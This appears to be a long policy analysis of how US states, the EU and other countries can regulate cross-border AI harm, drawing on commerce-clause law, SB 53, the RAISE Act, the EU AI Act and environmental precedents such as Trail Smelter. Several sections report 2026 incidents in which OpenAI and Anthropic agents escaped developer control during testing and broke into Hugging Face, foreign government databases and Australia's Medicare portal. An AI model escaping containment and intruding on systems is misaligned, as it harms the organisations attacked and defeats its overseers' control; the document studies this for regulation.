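Connecticut limits the smog-forming solvents in paint sold in its shops, so manufacturers in other states must meet those limits to sell there. It can't refuse the ozone that blows in from New York, but it can limit solvents in paint without source apportionment, a finding from EPA or help from the state where the paint is made.

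An affected jurisdiction can set terms for AI products in the same way, and this is probably the fastest step it can take alone. But the comparison with paint holds only for harm that comes with the product. When a paint company stops selling in Connecticut, its solvents stop arriving too. An AI developer's chatbot would likewise stop giving residents bad advice if the developer left the state's market, but its agents could still break into a Hartford hospital. The state can only bargain over harm that arrives without a sale, by threatening the company with lost sales unless it changes what it does elsewhere.

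### How far the Constitution lets a state go

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the *dormant Commerce Clause*. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the doctrine into rules against discrimination, excessive burdens and regulation beyond the state's borders. Its authors, Perault and Ramaswamy, write for Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes many state AI laws.

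A state discriminates if it favors its own companies over outsiders. The frontier AI laws of California and New York mostly avoid this, because a developer's duties don't depend on where it is based. But New York exempts academic research at "accredited colleges and universities in New York State", so a New Jersey university would not qualify. This flaw is minor, since universities seldom train models large enough for the law to cover.

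The rule on burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court reconsidered this rule and the one on borders in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in places like Iowa would bear most of the cost.

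All nine justices refused to treat a state law as automatically invalid because of its practical effects in other states. The law survived by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why the burden didn't condemn it:

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Can courts weigh that burden against the moral benefits? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Law stands |
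| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Law stands |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Law stands |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back to a lower court |

Only four justices found the burden insufficient, not a majority as Perault and Ramaswamy write. Five thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. An AI developer with better evidence of cost than the producers had might therefore win.

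The test could also disadvantage small states, because it counts only local benefits. Suppose a safety rule costs developers $100 million a year and prevents $2 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the country. New York, with about 6% of the population, would gain roughly $120 million, so the burden would not look excessive. Vermont would gain about $4 million. A court that followed the test literally could uphold the rule in New York and strike down an identical one in Vermont, although both would prevent the same harm. Judges rarely calculate this precisely, but the test excludes benefits to outsiders much as a host ignores harm to them.

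Courts still reject some state laws for reaching too far beyond the state's borders. In 2025, a federal appeals court blocked a Minnesota law that limited what manufacturers could charge wholesalers for certain drugs, even in out-of-state sales, if a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug. A duty to publish a safety plan before serving New Yorkers looks more like the pork law, since it is a condition of doing business in the state. But Perault and Ramaswamy point out that New York's law could cover a Seattle developer that has never dealt with anyone in New York, if another company builds a service there on its model. Applying the law to that developer is closer to what Minnesota did, and is probably the easiest part of New York's law to challenge in court.

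### Frazier's objection

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the pork case shouldn't protect state laws on how companies develop AI. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, and "a pig is a pig" either way, as he put it in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). But a frontier model takes months to train, and no developer can afford 50 training runs, one for each state. If New York's rules change how a company trains its model, people in Texas also get the changed model, or wait longer for it, although they can't vote in New York.

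Frazier adds in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that legislators sometimes admit they aim to protect people outside their state. The sponsor of New York's law hoped to keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world" safe. Frazier concedes that courts and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution bars states from regulating beyond their borders and where the limit lies. He would still have Congress regulate the development of frontier models and let states regulate how people use them.

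The natural reply is that New York is regulating sellers who choose to serve New Yorkers. Pork producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California, or give up California's customers. An AI developer can't easily make a separate model for New York, but it can still change its model everywhere or leave the New York market. The two cases also differ less than Frazier suggests, since keeping pork separate through slaughter and packing is expensive, and five justices took that cost seriously.

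Frazier's argument is strongest against rules that dictate how a model must be trained. It is weaker against the enacted laws of California and New York, which mostly require companies to write down their safety practices, follow them and report incidents, because one set of documents can serve every state. The objection that Texans can't vote in New York also applies to California. Without rules from other states, Texans would live with whatever risks California allowed its developers to take, with no vote there either.

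The reply is harder to apply to open models. A developer that publishes its weights can forbid their use in New York, but anyone can ignore the prohibition, so the developer may never have meaningfully chosen to enter New York's market.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, share most of their wording. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Both laws also prohibit materially false statements about that risk. They differ mainly in reach and enforcement:

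| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Required link to the state | None in the definition of a frontier developer | The model must be "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
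| Reports on risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

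California's broad definition may matter less than it appears, because California courts usually presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state. Many of the developers are based in California anyway, so for them SB 53 is their home state's law as well as a condition of selling there.

New York designed its version to fit California's. According to the National Law Review, Governor Hochul negotiated a $500 million revenue threshold to match California's. The shared threshold weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. It also weakens Perault and Ramaswamy's argument, made before either law took its final form, that these laws burden small startups, because developers below the threshold have lighter duties and few small companies can afford a training run large enough to be covered. The American Enterprise Institute generally favors free markets, but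 its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point.

The penalties are low. In California, only the attorney general can sue to collect them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest size subject to the strictest duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million.

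### The first test of SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, though the law seemed made for such a case. Before passing the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final text, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, unless the incident fits another category.

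California used its older laws instead. It opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

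California is suing OpenAI, a developer it hosts, partly over harm to outsiders, and its complaint cites attacks on foreign government databases. The suit is good evidence that hosts don't always behave as the simple calculation predicts, although California also has many residents and companies of its own to protect. California could sue because OpenAI is within easy reach of its courts, an advantage most affected jurisdictions can't count on.

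New York has not had a chance to enforce its RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17 and that developers can already register.

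### When the EU's AI Act binds a foreign company

The dormant Commerce Clause doesn't restrict the European Union, whose AI Act expressly applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. Supplying a model there in the course of business counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. The Act can also apply to a complete AI system when only the system's output is used in the EU. But an American developer that kept its model off the EU market would largely avoid the duties for general-purpose models, even if the model later harmed Europeans.

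Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than California's $1 million penalty.

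OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers, over the incidents in which their agents hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission asks, for example, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

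Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that they could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU.

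The companies' best defense may be the Act's exemption for research. The Act does not cover "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market, and both sets of hacks happened during tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

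The Act's text gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. If the agents ran on a model already for sale in Europe, the tests came after its release. If they ran on an experimental version, as California says OpenAI's did, the outcome may depend on whether that version counts as a new model. Commission guidance from 2025 treats what a provider builds from one large training run as a single model, which would help the Commission. But the guidance doesn't bind the EU's courts, and the Act would be much harder to apply to a version from an entirely new training run.

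### Where market leverage runs out

A broad research exemption would leave the most dangerous stage of development outside the law, since a company tests its strongest models before it sells them and might never sell them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to report on risks from internal use. New York's law applies to a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state, so it doesn't cover a model that stays on a developer's computers in Texas. New York could require more as a condition of letting the company sell its other products in the state, though the more it required, the more its law would resemble Minnesota's.

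The developer of an openly downloadable model may have no sales in the affected jurisdiction for a government to block. If it also has no other income or property there, it can ignore a fine. The government could still set conditions on cloud companies and other businesses that offer the model to its residents, but these would not reach criminals who run the model on their own computers.

A government can protect people who never bought a product by making safe conduct toward everyone a condition of selling it. Australia, for example, could let OpenAI sell ChatGPT to Australians only if the company searches its agents' logs every week and reports any break-in to the victim within three days. This works as long as the company whose agents cause the harm wants Australian customers.

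It must want them enough to pay for compliance. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $2 per resident in every market and leaves any market whose rules cost more than it earns there:

| Market | Residents | Most costly rule the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 450 million | $900 million a year |
| California | 39 million | $78 million a year |
| Australia | 28 million | $56 million a year |
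| New York | 20 million | $40 million a year |
| Vermont | 650,000 | $1.3 million a year |

Vermont could require a safety report but not an expensive series of tests. If the developer left the state rather than pay for them, Vermonters would lose the product and still face most of the risk from its agents. Even the EU has limited leverage. If delaying a new model by three months cost the developer $1 billion, it would leave the European market rather than accept the delay, and a company that expected its next model to be worth hundreds of billions might leave almost any market.

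Small markets can do better by copying larger markets' rules. Once a developer has written a safety report for California, sending it to Vermont costs almost nothing, so Vermont can have the same rule for far less than $1.3 million. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. States could also share what they learn. New York's regulator may pass incident reports to other governments, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. Vermont would then know more about the danger, but would still depend on larger markets to do much about it.

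### When the large market exports the cost

Frazier's complaint reverses the one about smog. A large market can adopt a rule that protects its own residents while people elsewhere bear most of the resulting losses. Suppose a rule prevents 10 units of harm but causes 30 units of loss, for example by delaying a useful medical model. If the state that adopts it gets half of the protection and bears a tenth of the loss, it gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. Everyone else gains 5 and loses 27, for a net loss of 22. Across all states, the net loss is 20.

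The complaint is fair where a rule protects something mainly local but changes the product for everyone. If one state forced developers to remove answers expressing political opinions that its residents disliked, and the developers could offer only one version, people in the other 49 states would lose those answers too. Chief Justice Roberts raised a similar concern about the pork law. He cited a 9.2% increase in farmers' production costs and worried that the law would affect producers who sold nothing in California.

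This objection is weaker for rules against catastrophes, because the protection spreads at least as widely as the cost. If California bears a tenth of the cost of a safety rule but gets only a hundredth of the protection, it will adopt too few such rules rather than too many. Texans who pay a little more for a model also get a safer one. But if California is wrong about the risk, everyone pays for protection that nobody needed. A duty to publish a safety framework would cost little if it proved unnecessary. The bill described in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), which would put "speed limits" on AI development, could cost much more, and it would be harder to defend as a rule about sales to Californians.

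Within the United States, Congress can settle such a dispute by overriding the state law. An American who objects to a European rule, or a European who thinks California's rules are too weak, has no comparable legislature to appeal to.

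## Acting between countries, where no higher government can step in

A country harmed from abroad has no equivalent of the EPA to petition. No UN agency can impose a plan on a foreign factory, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, can decide a dispute between two countries only if both have consented. Instead, countries have a general legal duty not to let their territory be a source of serious harm to others, plus whatever treaties they have agreed to. The most famous statement of that duty comes from an air pollution case.

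### The smelter at Trail

The lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stands about seven miles north of the US border. *Pollution* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) reports that sulfur dioxide from its 409-foot chimney devastated farms and timber in Washington State in the 1920s. Talks between the company and the farmers stalled, so the US and Canadian governments took over.

In 1935 the United States and Canada signed a convention on damage from Canada's Trail smelter, reprinted with the later awards in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952). Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932. Three arbitrators (an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman) would rule on later damage and on how the smelter should operate, and both governments promised in advance to carry out the decision. This promise replaced the federal authority that can step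 in between US states, but Canada could have refused to make it.

The tribunal's 1938 award was much smaller than the earlier payment, because most of the American claims failed:

| What the United States claimed for | Award | Tribunal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland and other land not used for timber | $62,000 | Fumes had reduced crops |
| Timberland | $16,000 | Fumes had killed or damaged trees |
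| Livestock | Nothing | No proof of injury beyond the loss of feed |
| Buildings in the town of Northport | Nothing | No proof of damage |
| Shops whose customers had become poorer | Nothing | Too indirect |
| Waste in the Columbia River | Nothing | No evidence |
| The cost of investigating the smelter | Nothing | Outside the convention |

Poor records weakened even the successful timber claim. The tribunal had to measure damage from January 1, 1932, but neither government had surveyed the trees as of that date. Fumes, fires and logging had all made young pines scarce, and nobody could say how much each had contributed.

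The tribunal also admitted that it didn't know enough to set permanent limits. It ordered an experiment, at Canada's expense, in which scientists tracked the gas with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders until 1940. They found that on calm summer nights the gas collected in a layer above the valley. When the morning sun warmed the ground, the gas came down and reached instruments many miles apart at almost the same time. The smelter could therefore prevent much of the damage by emitting less in the early morning.

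The final award, in 1941, limited the smelter's hourly emissions according to the season, wind and turbulence. For example, if a recorder partway to the border showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulfur dioxide for 40 minutes in the growing season, and the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its sulfur emissions by four tons an hour. If the air was also too still to disperse the gas, the smelter had to stop emitting sulfur. Both governments could inspect the plant. If they later disagreed about changing the limits, each would appoint a scientist. If those two couldn't agree on a decision or on a third scientist, the president of the American Chemical Society would choose the third.

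The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on the US Supreme Court's interstate cases, including those brought by Missouri and Georgia. It concluded that a country may not use its land, or let anyone else use it, in a way that sends harmful fumes into another country. But it limited this rule to cases where the injury was serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter.

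The Trail Smelter arbitration is the best precedent for a country harmed from abroad, but it had unusual advantages. The pollution came from one source in a narrow valley, and the two governments were on good terms. Even so, the American lawyer told the tribunal in 1940 that the problem had lasted some fifteen years.

### What the duty requires

The rule soon extended beyond fumes and friendly neighbors. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than three dozen sailors died. Britain couldn't prove that Albania had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case (1949) the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning.

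The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, wrote the duty out as a set of articles on hazardous activities. The International Court of Justice then explained it at length in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. Both describe a duty of *due diligence*, which means that a government must take reasonable measures to prevent harm but doesn't guarantee that they will work. Together they ask for roughly the following:

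| Duty | What the host government must do | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Make rules for private companies and enforce them | Require developers to secure their models and search their logs |
| Authorization | Approve a hazardous activity before it starts | Approve the training or release of the most capable models |
| Assessment | Study the possible harm to other countries first | Test agents for break-ins before giving them internet access |
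| Notice and consultation | Tell countries at risk and discuss prevention with them | Share test results and warnings with foreign governments |
| Vigilance | Keep up with new science and tighten the rules | Update the tests as models improve |

Several details would help a country worried about AI. The commission's definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and it requires more care as the danger rises. It judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so sincerely underestimating the danger is no defense. Somebody still has to decide which observers are well informed.

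Weak domestic law is no defense either. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed compensation from Britain for letting warships such as the *Alabama* leave its ports for the Confederacy. Britain replied that it had used the powers its laws gave it. The arbitrators objected that a government must amend its laws when they are insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government couldn't excuse itself by saying that no statute lets it inspect AI companies.

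The ICJ also concluded that a victim doesn't have to show that a private company acted on the government's behalf, because the wrong is the government's own failure to regulate. A victim must prove damage to claim compensation, but not to establish that the government is responsible. In principle, a host country could therefore violate the duty before any disaster happened.

Under the commission's articles, however, the affected country has no veto. If consultation fails, the host country decides for itself, taking the other country's interests into account. The articles also aren't a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). The ICJ's climate opinion was unanimous but not binding (Simmons & Simmons, *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*, 2025).

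They still matter, because both draw on *customary law*, which arises from what countries do in the belief that the law requires it. Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that such duties bind countries that have left or never joined the relevant treaties, including the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. But a government that denies violating the duty is hard to bring before a court.

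### Treaties with shared measurements

Europe's air pollution has many sources and crosses many borders, so separate arbitrations would have been impractical. In 1979 European countries, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. It committed its members to share information and research but set no emission limits. They later added protocols with specific targets.

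The convention's most useful part may be a shared monitoring program, known as EMEP, which collects measurements and models where each country's pollution lands. In simplified form, if country $i$ emits $E_i$ tons of sulfur and a share $t_{ij}$ of it lands in country $j$, then the total landing in $j$ is

$$D_j = b_j + \sum_i t_{ij}E_i$$

where $b_j$ comes from natural and unidentified sources. Diplomats called the resulting tables "blame matrices". The arithmetic is simpler than for ozone because sulfur deposits rise and fall roughly in proportion to emissions, so tagging a source and switching it off give similar answers.

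The program had centers in both Oslo and Moscow, and it worked through the last decade of the Cold War. Agreement on the figures didn't make everyone willing to cut, however. Suppose each ton of sulfur does 1 unit of damage where it lands, and cutting 10 tons costs 6 units in either of two countries:

| Who cuts 10 tons | Cost | Damage avoided in A | Damage avoided in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, mostly upwind | 6 | 4 | 5 |
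| Country B, mostly downwind | 6 | 1 | 7 |

B will cut without a treaty, because its own cut saves it 7. A won't, because its cut would save it only 4, although the two countries together would save 9. A treaty that made both cut would leave A 2 worse off and B 5 better off. Nobody can compel A to join, so B might have to pay A between 2 and 5.

This rewards the polluter, but countries have done it. In 1976 the Netherlands agreed to pay 34% of the cost of reducing the salt that French potash mines put into the Rhine. Britain was in something like A's position on sulfur. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler calculated in 1989 that the best program for Europe as a whole would leave Britain worse off. Britain had stayed out of the first sulfur protocol, signed in 1985, which required cuts of 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

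The United States and Canada made a separate agreement in 1991 that set limits on sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. It also requires each country to assess new projects likely to send significant pollution across the border and to notify the other country about them. In practice, they notify each other of major new sources within 100 kilometers of the border. They added an annex on ozone in 2000. A joint committee reports on progress every two years, but no court can order either country to comply.

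### How much the treaties achieved

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found that the 1985 sulfur protocol itself had no discernible effect on emissions, after allowing for which countries chose to join. The 21 countries in the protocol together cut their emissions by more than 50% by 1993, well beyond the target, but countries that expected to cut anyway had the most reason to join. France's switch to nuclear power, for example, would have lowered its emissions regardless.

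The evidence on nitrogen oxides is more encouraging. A 1988 protocol required countries only to hold their emissions at 1987 levels. Espen Bratberg, Sigve Tjøtta and Torgeir Øines (2005), in *Do Voluntary International Environmental Agreements Work?*, compared 25 European countries before and after the protocol. Emissions in countries that signed fell about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have, which would add up to roughly 16% over eight years. The method assumes that signatories would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other countries, which is hard to verify.

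Sulfur dioxide emissions fell between 1990 and 2020 by about 90% in the United States and more than 70% in Canada. The 1991 agreement between the two countries deserves little of the credit, because Congress had passed the main American limits a few months before the signing and Canada had begun its own program in 1985. The agreement was useful because it made domestic promises harder to abandon and gave each country earlier warning of the other's plans, but a federal plan does much more.

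Section 115 of the Clean Air Act offers other countries a possible remedy for American pollution. It lets EPA require a state to revise its plan if the state's pollution endangers another country that gives the United States equivalent rights. In January 1981, EPA's departing head made findings about acid rain in Canada that might have led to such revisions. The next administration didn't act on them, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1986 that it didn't have to.

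### Whether the duty covers AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the *precautionary principle*, which they consider a general principle of international law. The right to life requires governments to protect people as well as not kill them. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious or irreversible danger is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They accept that experts disagree about the probability of extinction, but argue that inaction is unlawful because the possible loss is so large.

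The ICJ's climate opinion supports the argument by treating precaution as part of due diligence. The argument is weaker where it relies on the right to life, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a government's own territory or jurisdiction. The United States reads its obligations under the main civil rights treaty that way. If courts accepted that reading, Australians could not invoke the right against an American failure to regulate, though Americans could. A duty to regulate also doesn't settle how strict the rules must be, since governments haven't agreed on a limit for the probability of disaster.

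The duty to prevent cross-border harm avoids the problem of territory because it protects foreigners. But the International Law Commission limited its articles on this duty to harm through an activity's "physical consequences", which must follow from the nature of the activity and not from someone's later decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion but not the danger that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

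On this reasoning, an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and shuts down a foreign hospital resembles the accidental explosion, while a criminal's use of an openly released model to attack the hospital resembles the later decision to go to war. The distinction is sensible, but even the escaped agent is a doubtful case, because the commission wanted a physical link between the activity and the harm, and a data breach may do no physical damage.

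The older rule from the Corfu Channel case has no such limit. It forbids a country to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other countries' rights, so it could cover computer attacks. But governments disagree about whether this duty of due diligence is binding law in cyberspace. The United States and Britain have said they don't see enough evidence of such a rule. A court asked to extend the rule to AI agents would have to address the objections of two countries where much frontier AI research takes place.

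### The pandemic as a test case

Miller, in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, argues that the Trail rule covers harm to human health and the economy as well as to the environment. If regulatory failure in China caused the COVID-19 pandemic, China might have violated the rule. Miller doesn't claim to have established that it did, and leaves the governments involved to settle the facts, perhaps through an arbitration like Trail.

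Miller would also reduce a country's compensation to reflect its own contribution to the harm. If a country lost $100 billion but could have avoided $40 billion of that with a competent response, it could claim at most $60 billion. The same approach would suit many AI harms, since a victim's poor security can make a break-in easier or its consequences worse.

Miller cites Sophie Capicchiano Young and Chimène Keitner, who question whether China could be liable and whether suing is practical. The practical doubts remain well founded. The harm was clearly serious, with perhaps 20 million deaths by Miller's account. But proving what officials did would require evidence that China controls, and no arbitration like Trail can take place without China's consent.

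In March 2025, Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China in a US federal court for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. China took no part in the case and doesn't accept the ruling. An appeals court had already dismissed most of Missouri's other claims because US law gives foreign governments broad immunity.

As a legal case, AI has an advantage over the pandemic because logs may record exactly what happened, but the developer holds them. The Trail tribunal could send investigators into the smelter only because Canada had agreed to let them in.

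### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia's government has protested the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its Medicare portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

A legal claim against the United States would be difficult even though OpenAI has admitted the intrusion. Minor effects would probably fall short of the serious harm that the Trail rule requires. To rely on the Corfu Channel case, Australia would have to show that the US government knew or must have known about the danger. A company's knowledge isn't automatically attributed to its government, and without a federal duty to report such incidents, US officials might not learn of one before the victim does.

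Australia's better argument would be that the United States failed to regulate. Australia could say that a diligent government would require developers to contain their agents during tests, search the logs and report break-ins promptly. But there is no obvious court to hear that argument. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbors. It refused to take part in the rest of that case, lost, and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

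Australia's remaining options are diplomacy and conditions on OpenAI's access to its market. It could also propose an agreement, like the one from 1991, under which each government would promise to pass on warnings about AI incidents that affect the other. This seems achievable because the two countries are close allies that already share intelligence, and neither would have to accept a court's jurisdiction.

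### AI treaties and rival governments

Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024, as the first legally binding international treaty on AI risks. It aims to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't specifically address extinction. Its members can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It exempts national defense, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like the 1979 air convention, it relies on reports and meetings and has no court of its own.

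A treaty with real limits would have to include both the United States and China, and each has reason to fear that the other would cheat. Tran sees their rivalry as a central obstacle to any global system of accountability. Each country might prefer that both slow AI development rather than race, yet still refuse to slow down alone.

Rival countries have sometimes agreed to limit harm that crosses borders. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, more than twice as powerful as predicted, dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of the crew later died. Public alarm about fallout grew, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each could detect the others' tests from a distance, and all could go on testing underground. An AI treaty would be harder to verify because training runs don't release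 radioactive material that other countries can detect, though inspectors might be able to monitor large data centers and their chips.

Tran suggests that a sudden, severe danger could create a brief opportunity for cooperation, as financial crises have done for the International Monetary Fund. This is plausible, but relying on it would mean waiting for a disaster or a near miss. Governments could prepare the measurements beforehand, as the 1979 convention did for air pollution.

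### Pooling the cost of accidents

Countries have set up funds to compensate for harm that prevention misses, without long disputes over fault. Tran draws on several of these systems for AI and identifies some features they share: liability without proof of fault, a pooled fund, and *channeling*, which directs all claims to one party so that victims don't have to work out who in the supply chain is to blame. Tran does not propose a specific institution.

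The treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents offer two working models. The oil system began after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled about 80,000 tons of crude off England in 1967. The amounts below are approximate because the treaties set them in an international unit of account.

| | Oil spills from tankers (1992 conventions) | Nuclear accidents (1997 supplementary convention) |
|---|---|---|
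| Who pays first, without proof of fault | The shipowner, up to $120 million depending on the ship's size | The plant's operator, normally with at least $400 million available |
| Who pays next | A fund that raises the total to about $280 million, or $1 billion in countries that joined an extra fund | A fund from member governments |
| Where the fund's money comes from | Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea | Mostly governments, in proportion to their nuclear capacity |
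| Usual place to sue | The country where the damage occurs | The country where the accident occurs |
| Is the United States a member? | No | Yes |

Both have features worth copying. The oil fund can pay for a spill even when the tanker can't be identified, as long as the oil came from one. An AI fund could similarly compensate a hospital when investigators know that an AI agent attacked it but not who ran the agent. The nuclear convention reserves half of its international fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened, which protects them if that country pays its own citizens first.

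The weak point of an AI fund is that the main host countries might not join. The Soviet Union, for example, belonged to no nuclear liability treaty when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and spread radiation across Europe, and it paid other countries nothing. Developers might support a fund that capped their liability, as the nuclear treaties do for plant operators, and affected countries could require developers to contribute to it as a condition of selling there. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite private AI companies. The oil model mostly avoids that objection because industry pays.

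A pool can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose ten developers share all losses equally, and one of them could spend $3 million on a safeguard that prevents $25 million of harm. That developer wouldn't buy the safeguard, because it would save only $2.5 million in contributions. The host had the same reason not to require a filter. If each developer had to pay the first $20 million of any harm it caused, the safeguard would save the developer $20.5 million, so it would have good reason to buy it. The shipowner's share serves a similar purpose for oil.

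The size of the harm limits what any of these measures can do. A fund the size of the largest oil fund, about $1 billion, could easily cover the $12 million loss from the hospital break-in in the earlier example, but only one ten-thousandth of the loss from a $10 trillion disaster.
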